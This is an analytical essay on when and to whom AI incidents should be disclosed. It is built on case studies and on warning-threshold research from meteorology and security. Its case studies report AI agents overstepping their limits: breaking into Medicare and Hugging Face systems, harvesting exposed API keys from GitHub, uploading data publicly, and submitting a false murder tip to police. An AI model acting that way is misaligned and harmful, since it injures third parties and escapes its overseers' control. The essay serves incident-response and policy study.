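| Event to detection | Agent enters the portal, 19 June | OpenAI has a record of it, by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| Detection to first notice | OpenAI's record, 12 August | Email to Services Australia, 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Notice to the right person | Email, 10 September | Prime Minister's office learns of it, about 19 September | About 9 days |
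| Right person to the public | About 19 September | Albanese's announcement, 24 September | About 5 days |

If OpenAI's staff noticed the intrusion a few days before they recorded it, detection was faster and the wait before the email was longer, but the total delay was the same.

More than half of the delay passed before anyone knew there was an incident to report. A reporting deadline would not have shortened that part, because such deadlines generally start when the company discovers the incident. Public criticism was mostly about the 29 days in which OpenAI knew and said nothing, which a deadline could have shortened a great deal.

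The remaining 14 days passed within the Australian government, and how serious that delay was depends on who counts as the right person to notify. If the aim was to repair the server, the right people were the agency's cybersecurity staff, and the email reached them in a day and a half. For a public warning, the right person is someone who can decide to issue one. The table measures the time until notice reached the Prime Minister's office because the prime minister made the announcement, but a lower official with that authority might have had the facts by 15 September, when the technicians confirmed them. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) later reviewed the government's response. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* covers companies' reporting obligations, but also how agencies escalate an incident and share information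 about it, so the department seems to have regarded the government's own procedures as part of the problem.

Companies give no notice of some events because they decide that none is needed. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI judged its agent's activity at the Institute of Health and Welfare not serious enough to disclose, since it "seemed consistent with public access". The agent had tried and failed to get the institute's non-public data just before it turned to Medicare. The failed attempt hurt nobody, but an agency that hears about such an attempt can check its defences before the next one.

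### Hugging Face, where the victim noticed first

OpenAI searched its old training runs only because of the earlier break-in at Hugging Face in July. Free Press Journal's *Explained* (2026) describes how an autonomous agent exploited flaws in the part of the platform that processes datasets and reached internal credentials. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, used its own AI systems to reconstruct more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions within hours, and told the public itself.

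OpenAI's agent spent days on the attack. According to the sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI did not notice for a week, by which time the threat had long been contained. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI publicly confirmed its part five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

The sequence of delays therefore has to be traced separately for each company. Hugging Face detected the problem early, and the people who found it could also fix and announce it, so they did not need to notify anyone else first. OpenAI took about a week to detect it, and its public confirmation then told people who was behind the attack, which they could not have learned from Hugging Face alone. The news reports do not give the exact time OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face, so the gap between its detection and its first notice is unknown.

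Unlike Medicare patients, some Hugging Face users might have been able to act. Developers keep models, datasets and access keys on the platform. They can replace a key in a few minutes and check whether anyone has tampered with their files. How much this would have helped depends on what the agent reached, which by OpenAI's account was limited private data. The five days without confirmation also matter, because the risk depends on the intruder. A user who thinks a criminal gang has the stolen credentials should expect the gang to sell or use them. If the intruder was a model in a test that has since ended, the user has less to fear but still has some reason to change the keys.

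OpenAI later published a technical report on the incident. Fischer and Presta note that it also allowed an outside investigation, which the evaluation organisation METR published in late August. Both reports were useful to people trying to prevent future break-ins, but they came out weeks after Hugging Face had contained the threat, too late to serve as a warning.

Australia was lucky that Hugging Face was watching. The Medicare intrusion had happened weeks earlier, and Services Australia apparently had not noticed it. Without the alarm at Hugging Face, OpenAI might have taken even longer to look.

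### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July Anthropic assigned its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form there and indicated that it might have information about a case, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

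Anthropic told the police on Wednesday 7 October, 81 days after the false tip, and informed the public two days later by publishing its report. The Associated Press does not give the date on which Anthropic found the tip, so it is unclear how many of the 81 days passed before the company knew about it. This matters for judging the company because on 6 October, the day before it told the police, its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Sydney inquiry that in OpenAI's place Anthropic would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic met that standard if its staff had only just found the Philadelphia tip, but fell far short of it if they had known since August.

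The notice went to the right place this time. Police staff searched the site's records and found the submission, which had been marked as spam and never forwarded to detectives.

Here too, there was nothing the public needed to do. A prompt call to the police would have reached whoever might otherwise have spent days on a false lead. In a worse case, a detective might have taken the tip seriously and told the victim's family that there was news. The detective would then have needed to tell the family the truth quickly. A public announcement about AI models and unsolved murders might well have upset many other families for no benefit.

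### Intrusions without names or dates

The public knows much less about Google's case. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only because the *Wall Street Journal* had asked it for comment. Fischer and Presta, who report this, give no exact dates for the break-ins, their discovery or any notice to the three companies, so only the total delay is known. Notice may also have passed through one more stage than in the other cases. If the laboratory's staff discovered the break-ins, they first had to tell Google, and Fischer and Presta do not say how long that took.

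Anthropic said in July that its own agents had compromised the systems of at least three organisations, and as of late September it had not named them.

In both cases the missing names probably matter more to ordinary people than the missing dates. Suppose one of the three unnamed companies runs an online shop, and the model accessed its customers' passwords. A customer who knew which shop it was could change their password there and anywhere else they had used it. Without the name, they could only do nothing or change every password they own. The companies may have written to their customers privately, and the break-ins may not have involved personal data. Fischer and Presta observe that most of the reported break-ins by AI agents exposed none.

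### OpenAI's disclosure targets

On 16 September, Services Australia had just confirmed the vulnerability, and most Australians had not yet heard of it. That day, OpenAI announced how quickly it would publish cases of misalignment, meaning model behaviour that goes against what the company or the user wants. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the procedure. Any employee may flag a suspected case. The safety and alignment teams then sort the cases, and an employee who thinks they have wrongly withheld one can take it to senior leadership. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Larger investigations take longer. The company may issue an initial notice before an investigation ends, although legal or security obligations can delay the details.

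These targets shorten the delay between detection and disclosure. Had they applied to the Medicare intrusion from 12 August, OpenAI would have announced it by 20 August under the six-day target or by 28 August under the twelve-day target, after 8 or 16 days instead of 29. Even by the earlier date, the intrusion would have been two months old.

In practice neither target would have applied. OpenAI says that complex cases involving third parties will generally go on the slowest track, for which Fried and Sabin report no fixed number of days. That track would cover the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents, and most likely any future break-in at another organisation. The deadlines apply mainly to incidents that stayed inside OpenAI, where a few weeks' delay makes little difference to anyone outside. There may be good reasons to go slowly when another organisation's security is at stake, but the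 public then gets the firmest promise about the incidents that threaten it least. Kwon's promise to notify the relevant parties immediately does cover the serious cases, but it concerns the organisation that the model broke into and sets no time for telling that organisation's customers or patients.

The targets do not address late detection, and the six cases OpenAI published with them suggest that it is common. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the cases as behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months. According to Fried and Sabin, one model uploaded material to a public file-hosting service as early as October 2025. If both statements are right, that upload went unnoticed for more than four months. Other measures may do more to speed up detection. OpenAI has cut off live internet access in the research environments concerned, and it says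 its current monitoring would have detected the activity on the Australian websites and paged staff to review it urgently. If that monitoring had been running and working in June, it could have removed most of the 54 days before detection.

One of the six cases did involve people who could have protected themselves. A model searched public pages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for API keys that their owners had left exposed. Such a key lets software use an online service at the owner's expense. The owner can cancel it in a minute and check their bills for unfamiliar charges. For these owners even twelve business days is a long wait, and they would probably never see an item on OpenAI's website. A short message naming the exposed key would be enough.

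## Reasons for telling experts first

The owners of the API keys exposed on GitHub could have protected themselves in a minute if someone had told them. Medicare patients could have done nothing with the news except worry. The case for warning people directly rests on four premises, and an incident can satisfy some of them without satisfying the rest:

1. Some of the people at risk can protect themselves.
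2. They can do so only if someone tells them in time.
3. Telling experts would not protect them as well or as soon.
4. The warning would prevent more harm than it causes.

If all four are true of an incident, the people at risk should get a warning without waiting for the experts to finish. If any of them is false, this argument fails, but there may be other reasons to publish, as there were after the Medicare intrusion.

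Hardly anyone disputes that people need to hear in time. Standing advice isn't enough. Someone who always rings relatives back on a known number may need no warning about this week's fraud, but many people don't keep up such habits, and even those who do wouldn't know from them that an intruder took over their assistant this morning. The serious objections concern the other three premises.

### What a repair can and cannot do

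Ordinary people can't patch a server, but when the provider patches it, every user is protected at once, including those who would never have read a warning. This is a strong reason to tell experts first about problems in AI systems that run on the provider's own computers.

Whether the repair makes a warning unnecessary depends mostly on time. A warning prevents further harm to a typical recipient only if that person can get it and act on it before the repair protects them. This is almost never possible when the repair takes an hour, but almost always possible when it takes three months.

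Repairs are often slow. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI's role in finding software flaws, examined 1,417 flaws reported through one large disclosure programme. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Many reports are never fixed. Outside maintainers fixed between 5% and 26% of the reports that finders sent them in bulk, compared with 58% to 94% in programmes that selected their reports more carefully. Those programmes differ in other ways too, but telling an expert clearly does not guarantee a repair. If the software runs on people's own machines, someone still has to install the fix, and in large organisations it can take more than six months to reach 90% of computers.

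A repair also won't retrieve copied emails or reverse a payment, so users may have work to do even after the engineers have finished.

Some evidence suggests that people act when they hear about a flaw. *Make notifications great again* describes several campaigns to notify those responsible for misconfigured name servers, the computers that translate web addresses. The notices significantly raised the repair rate among the people they reached, but contact details were very hard to find at scale. The recipients were mostly technical people looking after their own equipment, so the result is encouraging for developers who need to replace a key but is weaker evidence about everyone else.

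### Embargoes

Publishing a weakness before it is fixed can help attackers, so security researchers use coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder of a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit, reports it privately to whoever maintains the software. The maintainer then has a fixed period called an embargo, commonly 90 days, to release a fix before the finder publishes the details.

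Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used products, gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. The team insists on a deadline because for over a decade its researchers had let companies choose the publication date, and many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Under the 90-day rule, companies have failed to release a fix before publication for only 95 of 2,131 flaws. If a company fixes the flaw in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days so that users can install the update. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the company gets seven days instead of 90.

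An embargo makes sense only if nobody else is likely to find the flaw while it lasts. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that others rediscover about 5.7% of secretly held vulnerabilities in a year, or about 1.4% in 90 days at a steady rate. If AI tools made rediscovery ten times as common, the 90-day chance would be about 19%, and a long embargo would be much riskier. Nobody has measured the current rate, but public records list 10,326 different finders in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 3,987 a year earlier.

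Researchers disagree about how quickly attackers use a flaw once it is public. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) presents a dataset in which the median time from disclosure to the first trusted exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025 and 2026. Part of that fall may be an artefact, because a flaw disclosed in 2026 cannot yet have taken two years to be exploited. Lbath and colleagues looked only at flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed as exploited within 90 days, which makes the years easier to compare. They found a median of two to five days in every year since 2022, with no trend. In demonstrations, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was faster still, using published fixes to write attacks on web browsers within hours. Publishing full details weeks before a repair would be dangerous on any of these figures.

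Embargoes suit some AI flaws better than others. If the flaw is in the ordinary software around a hosted model, the provider can repair it on its own servers and should need far less than 90 days. If the flaw is in the model's behaviour, a complete repair may not exist. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* points out that such failures are probabilistic and that fixing them in the model is harder than patching a security hole. If the developer has published the model's weights, people are running copies that the developer can't update. In the last two cases, an embargo could leave users unknowingly exposed for three months and still end with nothing repaired.

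The same trick may also work on several companies' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. It found little sign that developers share reports with competitors, and recipients do not pass them on by default, so a researcher may have to find and notify each company separately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a partial remedy. Its six member companies signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, according to the forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). But each additional recipient makes it harder to keep a vulnerability secret. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties because it has seen such sharing lead to more leaks and slower fixes.

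### Withholding the detail without withholding the warning

An embargo needs to cover only the information that would help an attacker. Since July 2025, Project Zero has publicly named the company, the product and the date the deadline expires within about a week of reporting a flaw, while keeping the technical details secret. Willis (2025), introducing the policy, called it "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The team was still publishing these notices in November 2026. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists a report about macOS Frameworks that Apple received on 30 October and has until 28 January 2027 to fix.

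Willis mainly wanted to alert companies that build other firms' software into their own products. The notices contain no steps for ordinary Mac owners to take, so they aren't public warnings. But they show that a sender can admit a danger exists without explaining how to exploit it.

Warning users without revealing the weakness is sometimes harder with AI systems, because the protective advice itself can reveal it. "Don't let your assistant open calendar invitations" shows attackers where to look, and AI tools make such a hint more valuable by reducing the work of following it up. The sender could instead recommend something broader, such as disconnecting the assistant from all accounts until Friday, which is less convenient for users but reveals less to attackers. If criminals are already using the weakness, there is much less to hide, though copycats remain a concern.

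### Early findings are often wrong

The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, confirmed only about 5% of the vulnerability reports it received in 2025, according to Lbath and colleagues. AI is partly responsible for such low rates. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) describes models producing plausible accounts of flaws at machine speed, while maintainers still have to recreate the affected setup and check whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. If companies had warned the public about every report curl received, about 19 of every 20 warnings would have been wrong.

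But curl's figure is the worst in a range that runs up to 97% at wolfSSL, an encryption project, and by 2026 curl's maintainer was describing a stream of high-quality reports. The figure also concerns tips from outsiders, whereas a developer that finds its agent's commands in its own logs starts with much better evidence.

The Frontier Model Forum objects that short deadlines lead to premature and unreliable reports when they depend on a company having already analysed the root cause. That is a good reason not to demand a root cause within a day, but a weaker reason to delay a warning, because the users of a hijacked assistant need to know that someone is reading their email and how to stop it, not how the intruder got in. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* suggests a short initial report for severe incidents, which the company can amend later, and a public warning could work the same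 way. OpenAI waited for a complete account of the Medicare intrusion and still got the credentials wrong.

Some facts need hardly any investigation. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police in late September and told the police in early October. The police could check the tip by searching their own records, so calling them the day it was detected would have carried little risk of error. In less clear cases, how sure a sender should be depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

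### Candour and publicity

Companies that expect their reports to become public have a reason to put less in them. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, may be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The Frontier Model Forum says the value of information sharing falls quickly when participants fear penalties or lawsuits. The Forum is an industry body with an interest in making this claim, but the claim has some independent support. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* cites a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from discovery in court. It also cites research suggesting that firms afraid of litigation may deliberately keep fewer records.

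Aviation has dealt with this better than most industries. American pilots and other staff can report safety problems to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The scheme has collected more than two million reports since 1975. European rules go further by combining a duty to report with non-punitive treatment, as *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out. But copying the model is not easy. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined a similar scheme. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents, and recommends combining it with mandatory reporting and reports from citizens.

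Engineers can learn from a near miss without knowing which company had it, so reports written for that purpose can be confidential. But a warning has to identify the product, because users need to know which assistant to disconnect. The obvious solution is to write a full, confidential report for the regulator and a short public warning that gives the product's name, the danger and the steps users can take to protect themselves, but doesn't discuss who was at fault.

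That answers most of the objection, but even a bare warning shows lawyers that there is something to look for, and a company that fears issuing one may be slow to report the incident at all. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or regulatory credit for firms that disclose near misses. Legislators could also stop courts from treating a prompt warning as an admission of fault. It is hard to tell how much such protections would matter, because the best evidence on candour comes from individual doctors and pilots, whereas AI developers are companies with legal departments.

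### Will people panic?

Officials sometimes withhold warnings because they fear panic, but disaster sociologists have long thought this fear mistaken. Quarantelli (2001), in *The Sociology of Panic*, drew on research dating back to his own work in the 1950s and concluded that panic flight, in which people abandon even their strongest social obligations to save themselves, is very rare. He cites studies of a nightclub fire that killed 160 people and a concert stampede that killed 11, in which most of the people involved cooperated. Aguirre (2025), in *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters*, still finds it difficult to link emergency evacuations with panic.

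Quarantelli also describes a Swedish radio station that broadcast a fictional news programme about an accident at a nuclear plant. Within an hour, other media were reporting widespread panic. A systematic survey later found that fewer than 10% of listeners had believed the story at all, fewer than 1% had done anything in response, and nobody had fled. Because so few people believed the programme, this is weak evidence about how people would act if they did, but it is better evidence that journalists can report a panic that never happened. Such reports may help explain why officials expect panic.

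Mileti and Peek reach the same conclusion about warnings of nuclear accidents. In their view, people panic only under very specific conditions, such as being in a closed room with an obvious threat of death and an exit that clearly won't let everyone out in time. They think the belief that people will panic does more damage than panic itself, because it leads officials to withhold information that people will look for anyway.

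People can overreact without panicking. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, more than ten times as many people evacuated as officials had advised to leave. Of those who evacuated, 83% gave confusing and conflicting information as a reason. An AI warning could similarly lead people to disconnect safe assistants, especially if the provider and the government disagreed about which ones were affected. That would be a nuisance, but it is a reason to make the warning clearer rather than withhold it.

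The research applies less well to financial panics. Quarantelli explicitly leaves them to economists, and a bank run looks rather like the closed room, since the customers who withdraw first get their money and the last may not. If an AI agent broke into a bank's systems, the bank would have a better reason than most organizations to tell its regulator before its customers.

### Three cases

Suppose a provider's engineers discover that users can read one another's chats by altering a web address. They can fix the flaw within an hour, and the logs show that nobody has used it. A warning could tell people to delete sensitive chats, but few would read it and act in that time, and some would try altering web addresses themselves. In this case, telling experts first would protect people at least as well as a public warning. The engineers should fix the flaw first, and the provider can publish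 an account afterwards. If the logs show that a stranger did read some chats, the provider has to tell their owners, because fixing the flaw won't make a leaked password safe again.

Suppose an intruder has controlled an assistant since the morning, and 40,000 people have connected it to their email. The provider can cut the assistant off from every mailbox in ten minutes. It should do that before announcing anything, since the intruder can read a warning in the users' inboxes and might hurry to copy what is left. Users will still need to change any passwords stored in their mailboxes and, because the mailboxes may also contain invoices, tell their contacts to ignore requests for payment. The provider should therefore start preparing the warning at the same time as the repair and send it as soon as the intruder is out. Project Zero's seven-day deadline for flaws under attack is the nearest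 precedent in security practice, but it gives a company time to write a fix, and a week would be far too long here. If only the users can cut off the assistant's access, the provider has to warn them at once, even though the intruder will see the warning.

In the third case, fraudsters clone young people's voices from online videos, ring their grandparents and ask for bail money. Engineers can't fix this. Banks can delay unusual transfers and telephone companies can block some numbers, so both should be told, but neither can stop a grandparent from handing cash to a courier. The grandparent can hang up and ring the grandchild on a number they already have. The fraudsters know their own method, so a warning gives little away as long as it doesn't name the cloning software. Some people will hang up on a real grandchild, but they will call back a minute later. All four premises hold, and waiting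 for the police to finish investigating would only leave more people unprepared for the call.

### Who should hear first

The right order depends on who can remove the danger, how soon, and whether attackers are already using it.

| Order | When it is right | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts first | Experts can remove the danger before people could act on a warning, and nobody is exploiting it yet | The repair misses its deadline, or an attack begins |
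| Public first | People can protect themselves, experts cannot do it for them, and attackers already know the method | Someone finds a repair that protects everyone |
| Both at once | Harm has begun, and experts and the people at risk have different things to do | Experts need a few minutes' start to shut an intruder out |

Telling experts first is safe only with a deadline for warning the public, which should depend on the kind of repair needed. For a hosted system, the deadline might be hours or a few days. For software that people install themselves, closer to the traditional 90 days may be reasonable if there is no sign of an attack. The period should start when the finder sends the report, because the recipient may not notice it at first, as happened with OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal.

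The most difficult case is dangerous model behaviour that nobody can fully fix. Experts may need months to work on it, and a precise warning would show attackers how to cause it. If people are already using the model, the least bad option is probably an early warning that recommends a broad precaution and leaves out the mechanism. Users would have to give up some useful features for a while without a full explanation, so they would need to trust the sender a good deal.

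## False alarms and missed events: when to warn

A sender who waits for certainty will warn some people too late, but if the sender warns at every suspicious log entry, most of the warnings will be false alarms. Meteorologists have had a simple rule for choosing between these errors since the 1920s.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a protective action costs *C* and averts a loss *L* if the harmful event happens, and let *p* be the probability that it happens. People who do nothing expect to lose *pL* on average. People who act pay *C* whatever happens. Acting is cheaper on average when *C* is less than *pL*, so the sender should warn when

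*p* > *C*/*L*

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply this to Aesop's fable. They value an hour of six villagers' time at $60 and the three sheep a wolf might kill at $600. Responding costs a tenth of the possible loss, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Up to 90% of his alarms could then be false without any mistake on his part. The villagers apparently stopped responding when about 67% of his alarms had been false. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, an online retelling, the boy states his estimate openly and the villagers still call him an alarmist when no wolf appears, though one uneventful warning is hardly any evidence against a 5% estimate.

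For many AI warnings the threshold is lower still. If disconnecting an assistant for a day costs a user $5 in inconvenience and would prevent a $1,000 theft, the provider should warn once the probability passes 0.5%. For a hospital that uses the same assistant to pass urgent messages between wards, disconnecting it might cost $50,000 and prevent a $200,000 loss, so the threshold would be 25%. (All these figures are invented.) A single yes-or-no warning can't suit both. Roulston and Smith point out that anyone who issues one implicitly assumes a cost-loss ratio for the recipients. The provider could instead state the probability and let recipients decide, or write to hospitals separately.

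*L* is the loss that acting would avert, which may be much less than the total loss. For example, once an intruder has copied a mailbox, disconnecting the assistant no longer protects the messages in it. Both *C* and *L* should measure effects on the people at risk. A false alarm causes the company embarrassment and support calls, but its users bear most of the loss from a missed event. If the company considers only the effects on itself, it will warn too rarely.

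### Why most warnings of rare events are false

Suppose a provider's monitoring system picks up 1,010 suspicious signals in a year, of which 10 come from real attacks and 1,000 are harmless. The system flags 90% of the real attacks and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless signals, which gives 9 hits, 50 false alarms and one missed event. Because harmless signals outnumber real attacks a hundred to one, the false alarm ratio is 50 out of 59, or about 85%, even though the system correctly dismisses 95% of the harmless signals.

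A flagged signal therefore has about a 15% chance of being real, but that average mixes strong signals with weak ones, so a *C*/*L* below 15% doesn't by itself justify warning about every flag. Suppose a stricter setting would catch 60% of the real attacks and flag 1% of the harmless signals, giving 6 hits and 10 false alarms. The looser setting adds 3 hits and 40 false alarms, so only 7% of the extra warnings are right. If *C*/*L* is 10%, those extra warnings aren't worth sending.

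So far we have assumed that everyone who gets a warning acts on it. Suppose instead that each real attack threatens 1,000 people, and that 80% of them act on warnings under the stricter setting but only 60% do under the looser one, because it has given them more false alarms.

| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 9 | 6 |
| False alarms | 50 | 10 |
| False alarm ratio | 85% | 63% |
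| Share who respond | 60% | 80% |
| People protected | 5,400 | 4,800 |
| Protective actions taken | 35,400 | 12,800 |

The looser setting still protects more people unless the response to it falls below about 53% (4,800 out of 9,000). It also leads people to act 22,600 more times, assuming each false alarm also goes to 1,000 people. That is about 38 extra actions for each extra person protected, so the looser setting is worthwhile only if the loss averted is at least 38 times the cost of acting. For the user who gives up $5 of convenience to prevent a $1,000 theft, the loss averted is 200 times the cost, but for the hospital the ratio is far below 38.

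### If false alarms reduce the response

Roulston and Smith built a model of this problem. Let *q* be the share of people who respond. After a warning, the expected cost per person is

*qC* + (1 − *q*)*pL*

because those who respond pay for the action and the rest still face the expected loss. If *q* is the same wherever the sender sets the threshold, the best threshold is still *C*/*L*. If frequent false alarms lower *q*, the sender should set it higher.

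To estimate how much higher the threshold should be, Roulston and Smith first assume that forecasts of every probability from 0 to 100% are equally common, and that the share of people who respond equals the threshold, so 30% respond if the sender warns at 30%. When acting costs very little compared with the loss, the best threshold is then 1/√3, or about 58%, whereas the simple rule would put it near zero. The UK's Met Office was using 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, and Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect response might justify that choice.

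The 60% figure depends heavily on how quickly people lose patience, so it doesn't give companies general permission to keep quiet until they are that sure. In a more general version of the model, the share of people who respond is the threshold raised to a power, λ. At λ = 0 everyone responds, and the larger λ is, the less people tolerate false alarms. When *C*/*L* is 1%, recipients are mildly intolerant (λ of about 0.2) and confident forecasts are plentiful, raising the threshold from 1% to about 30% cuts the expected cost by more than half. When confident forecasts are rare and recipients are very intolerant, a higher threshold reduces the expected cost by less than 5%, because these recipients respond only to near-certain warnings, which the sender can rarely give.

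Confident forecasts are more common for some kinds of AI incident than for others. If a provider suspects that someone has hijacked its assistant, an hour spent checking the logs may take it from 15% confidence to near certainty, so a short wait is often worth the risk. With a new kind of voice-cloning fraud, there may be no logs to check, and waiting for certainty would usually mean giving no warning.

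Roulston and Smith admit that the relation between false alarms and response is poorly understood. People also watch what their neighbours do, and they may remember only recent alarms, in which case the best threshold changes over time.

### Evidence on the cry-wolf effect

Most of the field evidence comes from tornado warnings in the United States, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter found the largest effect in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), which compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. Other things being equal, a one-standard-deviation rise in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. This evidence is important because it measures the harm that warnings are meant to prevent. But the data do not record who heard a warning or took shelter, so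 they cannot confirm the most natural explanation, that people responded less to warnings where false alarms were more common.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 households after 17 severe weather events between 2008 and 2010, usually within a few weeks, and asked what each household had done. They compared the answers with each county's official false alarm ratio over three years. People in counties with higher ratios were less likely to have acted. The researchers estimated that a rise of ten percentage points in the ratio was associated with about 18% lower odds of acting.

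But residents had little idea what the ratio was. About 65% rated the frequency of local false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the official ratio was above 50% in most of the areas. Their ratings also didn't predict whether they acted. It isn't clear how a ratio that people don't notice could change what they do. They may learn without counting, for example by picking up a local habit of looking at the sky before going to the basement. Or counties with many false alarms may differ in some way that the researchers didn't measure. Only 11% of the sampled households took part. The ratio also varied only between 17 places, so the effective sample for this finding is much smaller than 804. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution".

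*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such link in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither a county's actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Here too, people thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates were unrelated to the actual ratio. Oddly, those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to protect themselves, as were those who thought warnings were more accurate. Perhaps people who take tornadoes seriously also pay more attention to warnings, including the false ones.

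The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Casualties depend on houses, roads and the time of day as well as on warnings. Survey results depend on who answers the telephone and what they remember. A survey confined to the Southeast may also miss differences that show up across the whole country.

The cry-wolf effect shows up more consistently in experiments, where researchers control the false alarms. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes an online study by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues. Over ten simulated seasons, participants saw forecasts and decided whether to spend points on protection. Those whose forecasts were prone to false alarms spent less than those with more accurate forecasts. In another experiment, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots tracked a target while watching for alerts about nearby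 aircraft. As the alerts became more prone to error, the pilots complied less and did better at the tracking task, so ignoring a poor alarm benefited them. But participants in a simulation soon learn whether a forecast was right, whereas, as Trainor and colleagues note, nobody officially tells the public that a tornado warning was a false alarm.

The cry-wolf effect is probably real, but it does not look large enough to justify withholding many warnings. Trainor and colleagues' estimate gives a rough idea of the effect's size in the worked example, where the looser setting raises the false alarm ratio by 22 points. If 80% of people respond under the stricter setting, the estimate implies that about 72% would respond under the looser one. Their larger estimate, for taking shelter rather than doing nothing, implies about 57%. Both figures are above the break-even point of 53%, though the second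 is only slightly above it.

The effect could be stronger for AI. Someone who doubts a tornado warning can look out of the window, but the user of a hijacked assistant usually has nothing to look at. A better comparison may be Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington State. Its residents can't see the dam upstream, so they have to rely on a siren to tell them if it fails, much as users would have to rely on a provider's message. According to Nautilus, the siren went off by mistake eight times in four years. The first time, in July 2020, people jammed the roads trying to get out. On later occasions, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that nobody else was coming. One resident said she would now wait and try to find out whether an alarm was real. This is only one town, and its alarms were all malfunctions.

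Missed events also damage credibility. Other participants in Hembach-Stunden's study received forecasts that often failed to predict extreme seasons, and they spent more on protection whether or not the forecast was for danger, because they had stopped believing forecasts of safety. If a provider keeps quiet about several break-ins, its users could stop taking its silence as a sign of safety, and some would then disconnect assistants that were working well.

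### False alarms and close calls

A tornado warning officially counts as a false alarm if the tornado passes a mile outside the warned area, and so does a siren set off by accident. Barnes and colleagues proposed in 2007 that forecasters instead place warnings on a continuum that includes close calls, where the danger was real but narrowly missed the people warned.

The public makes a similar distinction. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, and some of them thought the forecasters were lying. About 7% mentioned tests or faulty equipment, and 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm. Two people can therefore receive the same warning and form opposite opinions of the forecaster.

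What the sender says after a false alarm may determine whether people trust later warnings. In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for people who issue warnings, Mackie advises them to explain why a false alarm happened, because people who understand the reason usually respond just as well next time. A quick correction probably helps too. In January 2018, officials in Hawaii mistakenly sent phones an alert about an incoming ballistic missile and took 38 minutes to withdraw it. According to Nautilus, at least one person surveyed afterwards said they could never trust the agency again, while others said they would be more willing to take precautions next time.

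Distinguishing close calls from false alarms matters even more for AI warnings than for weather warnings, because a successful AI warning can look like a false alarm. Suppose a provider warns 40,000 users and no money disappears. If the logs show that an intruder tried to send invoices and failed, the provider should tell users so and count the warning as a close call. If an engineer mistook a colleague's test for an intruder, the provider should admit that the warning was a false alarm. If the provider said only that "the issue has been resolved", many users would guess that there had never been an intruder.

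### What could trigger an AI warning

AI incidents have no equivalent of the radar and spotter reports that tornado forecasters use, but some proposals describe how to decide which incidents need a response.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests eight criteria on ten incidents. The criteria are for deciding when an incident needs an international response, so the results apply only partly to public warnings. Assessors first check that AI was a cause and that the incident is in scope. They escalate at once if a model has helped someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, if someone has stolen a model's weights, or if the developer has lost control of a model. Otherwise they consider whether the incident shares a cause with earlier ones, how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders, whether it is irreversible, and whether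 a near miss has exposed a wider weakness. Five incidents were rated "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard". The authors judged the incidents themselves and acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently.

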